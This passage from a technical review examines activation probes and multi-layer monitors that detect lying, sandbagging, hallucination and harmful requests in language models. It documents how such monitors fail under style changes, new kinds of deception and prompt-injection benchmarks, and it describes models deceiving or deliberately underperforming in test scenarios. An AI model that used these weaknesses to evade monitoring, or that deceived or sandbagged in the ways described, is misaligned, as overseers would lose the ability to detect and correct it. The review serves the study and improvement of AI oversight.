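# Combining evidence from several layers to monitor the internal states of language models

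## Layers, activations and probes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it works through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and at each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token so far. A small classifier that takes activations as input can often detect whether the model is lying, making something up or helping with something harmful. This makes it a candidate for a monitor, a detector that flags dangerous states or actions while a model is in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind already runs such monitors on public versions of its Gemini model to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. The appeal is mostly cost. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the classifier adds almost nothing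 to the cost of running the model, while using a second language model to check every conversation could double it.

Most of these classifiers use a single layer, and nobody knows beforehand which one will work best. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that the best layer for detecting hallucinations (statements a model makes up) was 14 in one model, 16 in another and 18 in a third, although all three were of similar size. This is a reason to combine layers, but it is hard to tell how much the combination itself helps, because a monitor that uses more layers usually also has more adjustable parameters, and sometimes more tokens or better training data, than the single-layer monitor it beats.

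### How a transformer builds up its activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens; the other part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running vector to which all the layers add. Writing $h_0$ for the embedding and $f_\ell$ for the update from layer $\ell$,

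$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} f_j .$$

Whatever layer 5 adds to this sum is still there at layer 50 unless a layer in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

Neighbouring layers carry overlapping information because their vectors differ by one update. To estimate roughly how much they overlap with a toy calculation, we can ignore the embedding and assume that all updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, which is as different as they can be without cancelling. The cosine similarity between layers $\ell$ and $m$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is then $\sqrt{\ell/m}$ for $\ell<m$. This gives 0.98 for layers 30 and 31, and still 0.71 for layers 30 and 60.

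Real models look similar. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between adjacent late layers, and *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) finds that adjacent layers become more alike as models grow. For whole models there is a summary number, the "effective depth" of Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*:

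$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of layers $i$ and $j$, measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for comparing two representations. Put differently, it is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's perfect match with itself. If the layers had nothing in common, $D_{\text{eff}}$ would equal $L$; if they were all identical, it would equal 1. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30.

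A value this low does not mean that two layers are enough and the rest are wasted, because an update can matter a great deal while barely changing the total. Most of the overlap comes from adding the updates together, since even updates at right angles give $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Networks with random weights fall in the same low range. Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fall a further 20–44% below that reference, largely because their updates resemble one another.

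Two layers could look nearly identical overall and still differ in the small part that a monitor's classifier uses. In the activations that Lee and colleagues studied, for example, the direction that best separates invented from factual statements accounts for under 3% of the variance.

Some recent models modify the simple sum. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes a residual stream with several parallel vectors per token, which each layer mixes before adding its update: $X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$. Each row and column of the mixing matrix $B_\ell$ sums to one, so mixing preserves the sum of the parallel vectors, and only the added update changes it. But anyone building a monitor has to choose which vectors to use, and they may not be interchangeable. In a smaller test of such streams, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) found that restoring one stream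 repaired about 16% more of the damage from an ablation than restoring another, although the two looked much alike.

### Linear probes

These classifiers are called probes, and they come from research on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network, took the features $h_k$ at each layer $k$, and trained a separate linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$, to predict what the image showed. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since a probe takes a reading without influencing the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

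For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a lie?", the linear probe reduces to logistic regression on one layer's vector:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per dimension of the residual stream and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both so that $p$ is near 1 on examples labelled "lie" and near 0 on the others. The monitor raises an alarm when $p$ exceeds a threshold. Language models differ from the 2016 image networks in that the best layer to probe tends to be somewhere in the middle. This isn't very surprising, because an image classifier's last layer is trained to separate the same classes the probe predicts, whereas a language model's last layer isn't trained to separate lies from honest answers.

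Alain and Bengio also explained why probes did better on later layers, even though each layer computes its features from the layer before and so can't contain more information about the input. They argued that a network makes information easier to use. In their example, a photograph of a lion and a page of hexadecimal digits represent the same file, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to run from the lion. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applies the same logic to monitors. Activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so they hold no information about danger that the full text lacks.

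The same argument applies to combinations of layers. Across all tokens, sixty layers together contain no information that the first layer lacks. A second layer can still help by representing the signal in a form that a small classifier can learn from limited data, or by providing another noisy measurement of it.

A response has many tokens, and each has its own vector at every layer, so a probe also needs a rule for combining tokens within a layer. Common choices are to use the last token, average over all tokens, or use an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, found that averaging did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads (eight separate sets of weights over the tokens) mostly beat averaging on the first collection. If a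 design improves how both tokens and layers are combined, researchers can easily attribute the gains from one to the other.

### Designs that use more than one layer

The table sets the single-layer probe beside the main alternatives, with rough sizes for a model of 60 layers and width 5,000.

| Design | What training fits | Numbers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probe | One weight per dimension of one layer, and a constant | 5,001 |
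| Layer ensemble | A separate probe on each layer; the average has no weights of its own | 25,005 for five layers; 300,060 for all 60 |
| Concatenation probe | One weight vector over all layers laid end to end | 300,001 |
| Stacking | A few features per layer, then a second predictor on all of them | With one probe score per layer: 300,060 for the probes, 61 for the second predictor |
| Cross-layer attention | A projection to 128 dimensions, a small transformer over the layers, a final classifier | About 840,000, or 1.04 million with two encoder layers |
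| Subspace | 100 directions in one layer, then a probe on the 100 coordinates | 500,000 for the directions, 101 for the probe |
| Readout | Nothing, or a linear map from each layer to the final one | 0, or 25 million per layer |

The attention row uses the dimensions from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) and assumes a feed-forward block of the usual proportions. The subspace row follows *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which keeps the 100 directions along which one layer's activations vary most. Finding those directions requires no labels, so only 101 of the numbers depend on labels marking which examples are lies. A readout translates a vector into something else, such as predictions of the next token, and reusing the model's own output matrix for this adds no numbers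 to learn.

Counting parameters only gets one so far. A layer ensemble and a concatenation probe over all 60 layers have practically the same number of weights, and if the ensemble averages raw scores they even have the same form:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell}(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell) = w_{\text{all}}\cdot[h_1;\dots;h_K]+b .$$

The ensemble and concatenation differ in how training finds the weights. In the ensemble, each probe is trained to solve the whole problem using only the 5,000 numbers from its own layer. Concatenation fits all the weights jointly, so unlike a single-layer probe, it can put a weight on layer 30 and the opposite weight on layer 20, which isolates what layers 21 to 30 added. But it has 300,000 weights to fit, often from a few thousand examples, so it can easily fit noise. Lee and colleagues chose averaging over concatenation partly for this reason.

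Ensembles often average probabilities, after the logistic function, so that one layer with an extreme score can't dominate the result. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this over six layers. It excludes any layer whose probe ends training with a loss above 0.6 (a constant guess would give a loss of about 0.69). None of the final probes exceeded that limit.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the number of layers and the number of parameters independently. To detect lies in four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, they built a probe related to stacking, with one small network per layer and a head that combines the networks' outputs. They set the probe's size between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, regardless of how many layers it covered. They added layers from the output inward, and only the first hidden layer they added made a crucial difference.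 On kinds of lies absent from the training data, further layers did not always help, while extra parameters kept helping. So when a large multi-layer probe beats a small single-layer one, the cause may be its extra parameters rather than its extra layers.

### AUROC, recall and rare dangers

Researchers mostly compare monitors by AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

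$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The other important measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of dangerous cases the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of harmless ones.

Two monitors can have the same AUROC but detect different numbers of dangerous cases at a low false-positive rate. For example, two monitors might each score 100 harmless cases and 4 dangerous ones. Monitor A gives its five highest scores to harmless cases and the next four to the dangerous ones. Each dangerous case outranks 95 of the 100 harmless cases, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only one harmless case above the threshold, so Monitor A detects none of the dangerous cases. Monitor B ranks three dangerous cases above every harmless case and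 the fourth below 20 harmless ones. The dangerous case ranks higher in 380 of the 400 possible pairings with a harmless case, so the AUROC is also 0.95, but Monitor B detects three of the four dangerous cases at the same false-positive rate.

Monitor A catches every dangerous request if its operators accept a false alarm rate of 5%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a million requests contain 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor flags those along with about 50,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to check about 500 false alarms for each dangerous request. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it always compares one case from each class, regardless of how rare either class is.

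Real monitors can also have a high AUROC but miss unsafe behavior at a low false alarm rate. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an AI agent, running every case ten times. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Gao had required 40 such cases, so considers the evidence too thin for a firm verdict. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% at the 5% setting.

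Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless task $n$ times, and each check independently has probability $p$ of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.05$ and $n=10$, this is about 40%.

Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. By Gao's formula, certifying with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, and certifying that it is below 1% takes at least 299. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no results at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples. On unfamiliar deception data, which had enough harmless examples, its five probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 and detected only 2–8% of the deception at that rate.

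It is still reasonable for researchers to report AUROC, because it measures how well a representation separates two classes without requiring them to choose a threshold or decide how many false alarms to tolerate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives this reason for using it, but concedes that a deployed lie detector would need strict limits on false positives.

### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between a monitor's training data and the data it processes in use. The term covers at least three problems.

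The topic or style of a text may change while the danger stays the same. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on emails and tested them on text messages. When the training set had one to ten spam examples, adding many harmless examples raised AUROC on the text messages by 0.012 but lowered recall at 1% false positives by 0.031, so whether the added examples helped depended on the measure.

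Probes at Google DeepMind performed worse when inputs changed from short prompts to long ones and from single questions to conversations. Length alone can make a probe that averages over tokens fail, because a harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up half of a 200-token prompt but 1% of a 10,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the probe combines tokens, while still using one layer.

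Probes usually do worse on kinds of dangerous behaviour that were not in their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined 2,000 deception probes and argues against a universal one. On one dataset, matching the probe to the type of lie raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The lower score means that the unmatched probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Larger detectors have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained whole language models to say whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Training on one type of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

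The remaining difference is who wrote the text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls detection on-policy when the detector works on the model's own generations, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy data are convenient and sometimes the only option. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, recorded nine AI agents, several of them closed commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. They replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. Such a probe detects how one model represents another's deception, which may not resemble what happens inside a model that is deceiving someone.

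Training on a model's own text seems to help somewhat. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared a detector trained on the model's own text (on-policy) with one trained on other text (off-policy), using lies that a 70-billion-parameter model told without being instructed to lie. In paired comparisons of lies with honest answers, the on-policy detector scored 0.72 and the off-policy one 0.53. But the on-policy detector flagged 2% of these spontaneous lies at the threshold used in practice, even though its AUROC was 0.98 when they were pooled with lies told on instruction. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that off-policy training data had caused earlier detectors to fail on new kinds of lies, so they used lies that the models themselves had produced, but their detectors still failed to generalise.

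## A deception probe on one layer, and how such probes fare on new data

The most influential deception probe uses a single layer. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, presented it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on layer 22 of 80 in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, in scenarios very different from its training data. Many later studies reuse the training method or the test data and mostly get much lower scores. Their attempts to explain the lower scores are relevant to whether using more layers would help.

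### Training a probe on intent

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two training sets. One consists of instructed pairs, in which the model processes the same true statement twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply and leave out its last five tokens. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which uses the same method, both copies stop at "The blue whale is the", where the model could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". The probe receives only the activations for these reply tokens. Since the tokens are identical in both copies, their activations can differ only because of the instruction, and the researchers hope the difference reflects an intention to deceive.

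The other training set consists of role-playing scenarios. Each gives the model a character with a reason to lie, asks about something the character would want to hide, and pairs an honest answer with a deceptive one. Here the two answers differ in wording, so a probe can learn from their content as well as from the model's intent. The results below are for the probe trained on instructed pairs, which was also tested on the role-playing scenarios.

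The probe is a logistic regression on activations rescaled to zero mean and unit variance in every dimension. It is trained with a strong L2 penalty on large weights ($\lambda = 10$). The penalty matters because short statements provide little data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which reproduced these settings on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, used 306 facts, typically with six usable tokens each. Counting both copies of each fact, this gives about 3,700 token vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier without a penalty can almost always fit any labels, even random ones.

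To score a response of $T$ tokens, the probe scores each token and averages:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot z_t, \qquad z_t = \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension in the training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activation, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active parts). Logistic regression did best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text.

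### What the probe detected

The tests used Llama-3.3-70B's own responses. In the insider-trading scenario, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to report this honestly. In the sandbagging scenario, the instructions tell the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others. The high AUROCs were a strong result because a probe trained on unfinished one-line facts might not have worked on any of these responses. The AUROC for role-playing was 0.964, near the bottom of the range.

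The probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. But ordinary chat is an easier comparison than a monitor would face, because it contains no insider trading or pressure to lie. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting an unusual situation. The false-alarm rate could also be higher than 1% for honest answers given under temptation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

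Such false alarms do occur. In one test from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Gemma-2-9B plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard instructed-pair probe flags the answer as deceptive. Another probe, trained on pairs about overt lies, correctly rates it as honest. The paper speculates that the standard probe responds to whether an answer suits the role, which would make a truthful answer look deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The standard probe also flags many harmless pieces of fiction.

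The test sets can also omit the cases that are hardest to judge, which a monitor in use would still have to score. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reused Apollo's scenarios but excluded the responses that GPT-4o labelled as ambiguous, which made up 19–46% of each dataset.

### How much the layer matters

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose layer 22 by comparing trained logistic-regression probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) used the same model but chose layer 33 and logistic regression on activations averaged over tokens, because this setup transferred best between several kinds of true and false statements.

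The choice of layer hardly matters on data similar to the training set. In the layer sweep of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. All the probes used layer 12 because the rule was to take the earliest of the best layers. The best probe scored 0.992 on AI Liar, a dataset where, as in the training pairs, identical answers are honest or deceptive depending only on the system prompt. On the role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differ, the best of the five probes scored 0.706, far below the original's 0.964. The paper suggests that the smaller model is responsible. That may be right, but the ten layers scored too similarly on the training data for the sweep to show which of them would have worked best on role-playing.

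*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared how much a probe's performance depends on the layer, the wording of the instructions, the factual statements and the tokens. In an analysis of variance across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

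These figures probably understate how much the choice of layer matters. The Gemma experiment compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, all from the middle or later part of the model. It also combined three validation datasets, so if different layers suit different kinds of lie, the differences between layers can cancel out.

The best layer for detecting a lie depends on the kind of lie. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark of lies that open models told in several settings, which vary in the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using 1,000 examples from another dataset, and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives the AUROCs for logistic regression. The last column is for probes trained on half of the test dataset itself.

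| Dataset | The lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset (66% depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | On instruction, the model misrepresents what it is, for example by posing as a human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, the model picks an answer it believes to be wrong | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
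| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

On harm-pressure choice, the probe was a weak detector at the shallower layer and inverted at the deeper one, where it tended to rank lies below honest answers. Its average over the four datasets is just under 0.5 at either layer. Choosing the better layer for each dataset in advance would raise this only to about 0.55. Combining the layers could exceed that figure, because a combination can do better than its best member. But the probe is badly inverted at both layers on the last dataset, and averaging two inverted scores is unlikely to correct them.

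The last column suggests that a single depth held a usable signal, but the comparison is imperfect because those probes used activations from a follow-up question ("Was your last response deceptive?") rather than the response itself. More flexible probes didn't close the gap either. A classifier that also used products of pairs of features averaged 0.42 over both depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. Goyal, Cen and Ho had found that extra parameters kept improving performance on unfamiliar lies, so the benefit of a larger probe seems to also depend on the data.

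### Changes of style and scenario

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the choice of layer caused such failures, using Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed under eight changes of writing style. Adding varied styles to the training data, without adding layers, brought the average back to 0.979–0.983 on styles not included in training. This worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. Probes on larger models had seemed more fragile, which the paper also attributes to narrow training data.

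Probes also failed to transfer between domains of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* attributes this to differences between domains in the directions that separate deceptive from honest text. It rejects the explanation that different kinds of deception are easiest to detect at different layers, say 15 and 25. That explanation would have been the most encouraging for combining layers, because a probe using both layers would catch both kinds. The paper also finds that one dimension isn't enough to capture deception, with AUROCs of only 0.61–0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recover the signal. It rules out that the probes were merely detecting the model's uncertainty about its next token, since correcting for that changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

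An independent replication of the Apollo experiment tested five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, probing each at 27.5% of its depth to match the original's layer 22 of 80. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets: role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging. Probes averaged AUROCs of 0.88–0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset, but the mean over 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging were inverted in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. These results don't contradict the original ones, because the small models only processed text that Llama-3.3-70B had written and may represent deception less clearly.

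The sandbagging data may be part of the problem. Its responses are answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas the role-playing responses are free dialogue. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe scored a suspiciously high 0.99 or more when trained and tested on sandbagging. A score based only on which question set an item came from, without any activations, reached 0.946. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the topic rather than detecting sandbagging.

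The choice of tokens also made a large difference. In a follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221 on sandbagging, while averaging over only the last four tokens at the same layer gave 0.577.

The layer may still have contributed to the inversion. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* also trained a probe on role-playing and tested it on sandbagging with Llama-3.1-8B, but used layer 15 of 32. Its probe scored 0.606, while the replication's scored 0.157 at a shallower layer of the same model. The two tests used different sets of labelled responses, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the layer. On insider trading, the layer-15 probe scored 0.706 when the model had to report its trade and 0.874 when it had to confirm an earlier denial. Restricting the probe to selected principal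 components, the directions along which activations vary most, improved transfer on all three test sets.

Probes on larger models have the same problem. In July 2026, the research group Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition on models of 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. On one validation dataset, the organisers' strongest baseline probe scored 0.950 for the Qwen family but 0.475 for the Nemotron family. On the other, harder dataset, it scored between 0.464 and 0.617.

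EleutherAI, which led the competition for most of the month, trained more than ten kinds of linear probe. Probes that did well on the development data often performed at chance or worse on new data. After the competition, its researchers tested the five probes they still had on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but worse than chance on at least one, by a statistically significant margin.

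EleutherAI's final entry therefore relied mostly on text. A second model, Qwen 3.5 9B, checked the claims in each answer, and this method alone reached an average AUROC of 0.926. A version with access to the audited model's internals reached 0.945. It used a single linear probe, but only when the transcript included tool use and the second model found no factual claim to check. It also used the audited model's own verdict on whether its answer was honest, so the 0.019 gain does not measure what the probe added. The competition also favoured text-based methods because many of its lies were simple factual errors, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water. A lie about the model's goals would be harder to check this way.

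### Why a probe can rank lies below honest answers

An AUROC of 0.14 is in one sense better than 0.5, because reversing the scores would give 0.86. But an operator would need labelled examples from the new data to know to reverse the scores, and with those examples it would usually make more sense to train a new probe.

A toy model shows how inversion can arise and what averaging over layers does to it. Suppose that a layer has two relevant features, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. One tracks whether a statement is false and the other tracks a theatrical tone. In the training data, lies score 1 higher than honest answers on both features, so the best linear probe weights them equally. Its AUROC is

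$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the average scores of lies and honest answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the training data $\Delta = 2$ and $s=\sqrt{2}$, which gives 0.84. In the new data the lies are terse and the honest answers theatrical, so lies score 1 higher on falsehood but 2 lower on tone. Now $\Delta = -1$, and the AUROC is 0.31.

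Next, suppose that four layers contain the same two features with independent noise, and a layer ensemble averages the four probes. Averaging halves $s$. AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.98 on the training data but falls from 0.31 to 0.16 on the new data, because averaging reduces the noise without correcting the direction the probes learned. In real models neighbouring layers share much of their noise, so both changes would be smaller. A probe that used only the falsehood feature would score 0.76 on both datasets with one layer and 0.92 with four. Extra layers can therefore help considerably on new data if the probes have learned a direction that transfers.

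Ying and colleagues looked for such a direction in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly on a dataset in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person. That dataset counts a true statement as a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, though some inversion is unsurprising with labels defined this way.

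A probe trained on all the domains together, still at layer 33, did well on every one. So a single layer contained a direction that worked for all of them, which training on narrower data hadn't found. But the test examples came from the same domains as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the combined probe would detect a kind of lie it wasn't trained on.

Ying and colleagues could account for almost all the differences in transfer with one measure of similarity between two probes' weights:

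$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The expression equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, so differences between the probes along directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on it. It predicted AUROC on other domains with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This fit is less remarkable than it looks, because one of the two probes was trained on the test domain and separates its classes almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores must do well there too. Operators can use the measure to diagnose a failure, but not to predict one on unlabelled data.

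The geometry also changes when developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat assistant. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. A direction that transfers to new data may therefore stop doing so after further training.

### A detector with access to every layer

A linear probe on one layer could be failing because it is too simple. Hopkins and colleagues tested a much more flexible detector. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter, using LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. As the model computes its answer, each layer can draw on the whole conversation's activations at that depth and adds its results to the residual stream. The detector can therefore use signals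 from every layer and learn how to combine them.

The training data came from a collection of about 200,000 labelled responses in 12 settings where pressure led models to contradict beliefs they had expressed when asked neutrally. Each detector trained on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types. Fine-tuning raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, with most of the gain coming within the first 400 examples. On new kinds of lies, AUROC was 0.70–0.75, and combining more datasets didn't improve it. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked, with no special training.

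A detector that can use every layer can still fail on new kinds of lies, which weakens the case for combining layers. Combining them can repair very little if the failure comes from training data in which superficial features predict the labels. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did. Probes at every layer could learn the same features, and averaging the probes would preserve the mistake, as in the toy model.

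But the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on how well multi-layer probes can perform. Fine-tuning changes very many computations, which makes it easy to fit peculiarities of the training data. A layer ensemble has far less freedom to do this, so it might generalise better. Hopkins and colleagues leave open whether methods based on representations would do better than theirs.

Their labels were also uncertain. A check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, and the models may not have represented some of the "lies" as lies. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led models to choose it and then justify the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't concealing anything. There may then be no signal of deception at any layer, in which case combining layers wouldn't help.

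### Changing the training pairs

The other remedy is better training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested how far this can go with one layer of Gemma-2-9B by varying the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, plus seven control pairs and 34 variations in wording. Each pair was used to train a probe on layer 20.

The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The best single replacement, selected on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but that choice relied on the test data, so the figure overstates what an operator without labels could achieve.

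Two checks suggest that the advantage of matching isn't all luck. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated new test sets for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 types, although it was among the three best probes on only eight. Some of the real datasets remained difficult. On sandbagging, the best match raised AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

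Probes trained directly on each test dataset, at the same layer, scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that performance may come from shortcuts, such as the question sources in Apollo's sandbagging data. Even so, better training data could improve a single-layer probe a great deal before a second layer becomes necessary.

The targeted probes also overlap, and the 16 types of deception fall into only four groups based on the correlations between the probes' scores. In one group of six, which includes white lies and forgery, the scores correlate at 0.84 or more, but another group of six is much less uniform. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests combining several specialised probes, which would take about as much compute as a layer ensemble of the same size. A fair test of extra layers would therefore also compare them with the same number of differently trained probes on one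 layer.

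## Averaging neighbouring layers compared with learned attention over layers

Two methods for detecting hallucinations combine layers differently. Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), from Suresh and colleagues, trains a small transformer to weight the layers for each answer. LayerMix, from Lee and colleagues, trains a separate probe on each of the five best layers and averages their scores. When Lee and colleagues ran both methods on the same activations, LayerMix did better, but it barely beat a probe on a single well-chosen layer.

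### How CLAP works

Suresh and colleagues expected the most useful layers to vary from task to task, so they let the probe learn which ones to use. For each answer, they record the activation at every layer for a single token, the marker that ends the response. CLAP therefore uses more layers than an ordinary probe, but no more tokens (some other designs attend over both). It then works in four steps:

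1. A learned matrix $W$, the same for all layers, shortens each layer's vector $x_\ell$ from, say, 4,096 numbers to 128, giving $z_\ell = W x_\ell$.
2. The shortened vectors form a sequence in layer order, like the words of a sentence. An extra learned vector $c$, the summary token, goes in front.
3. A transformer encoder with one or two layers processes the sequence and gathers information from all the layers into the summary token.
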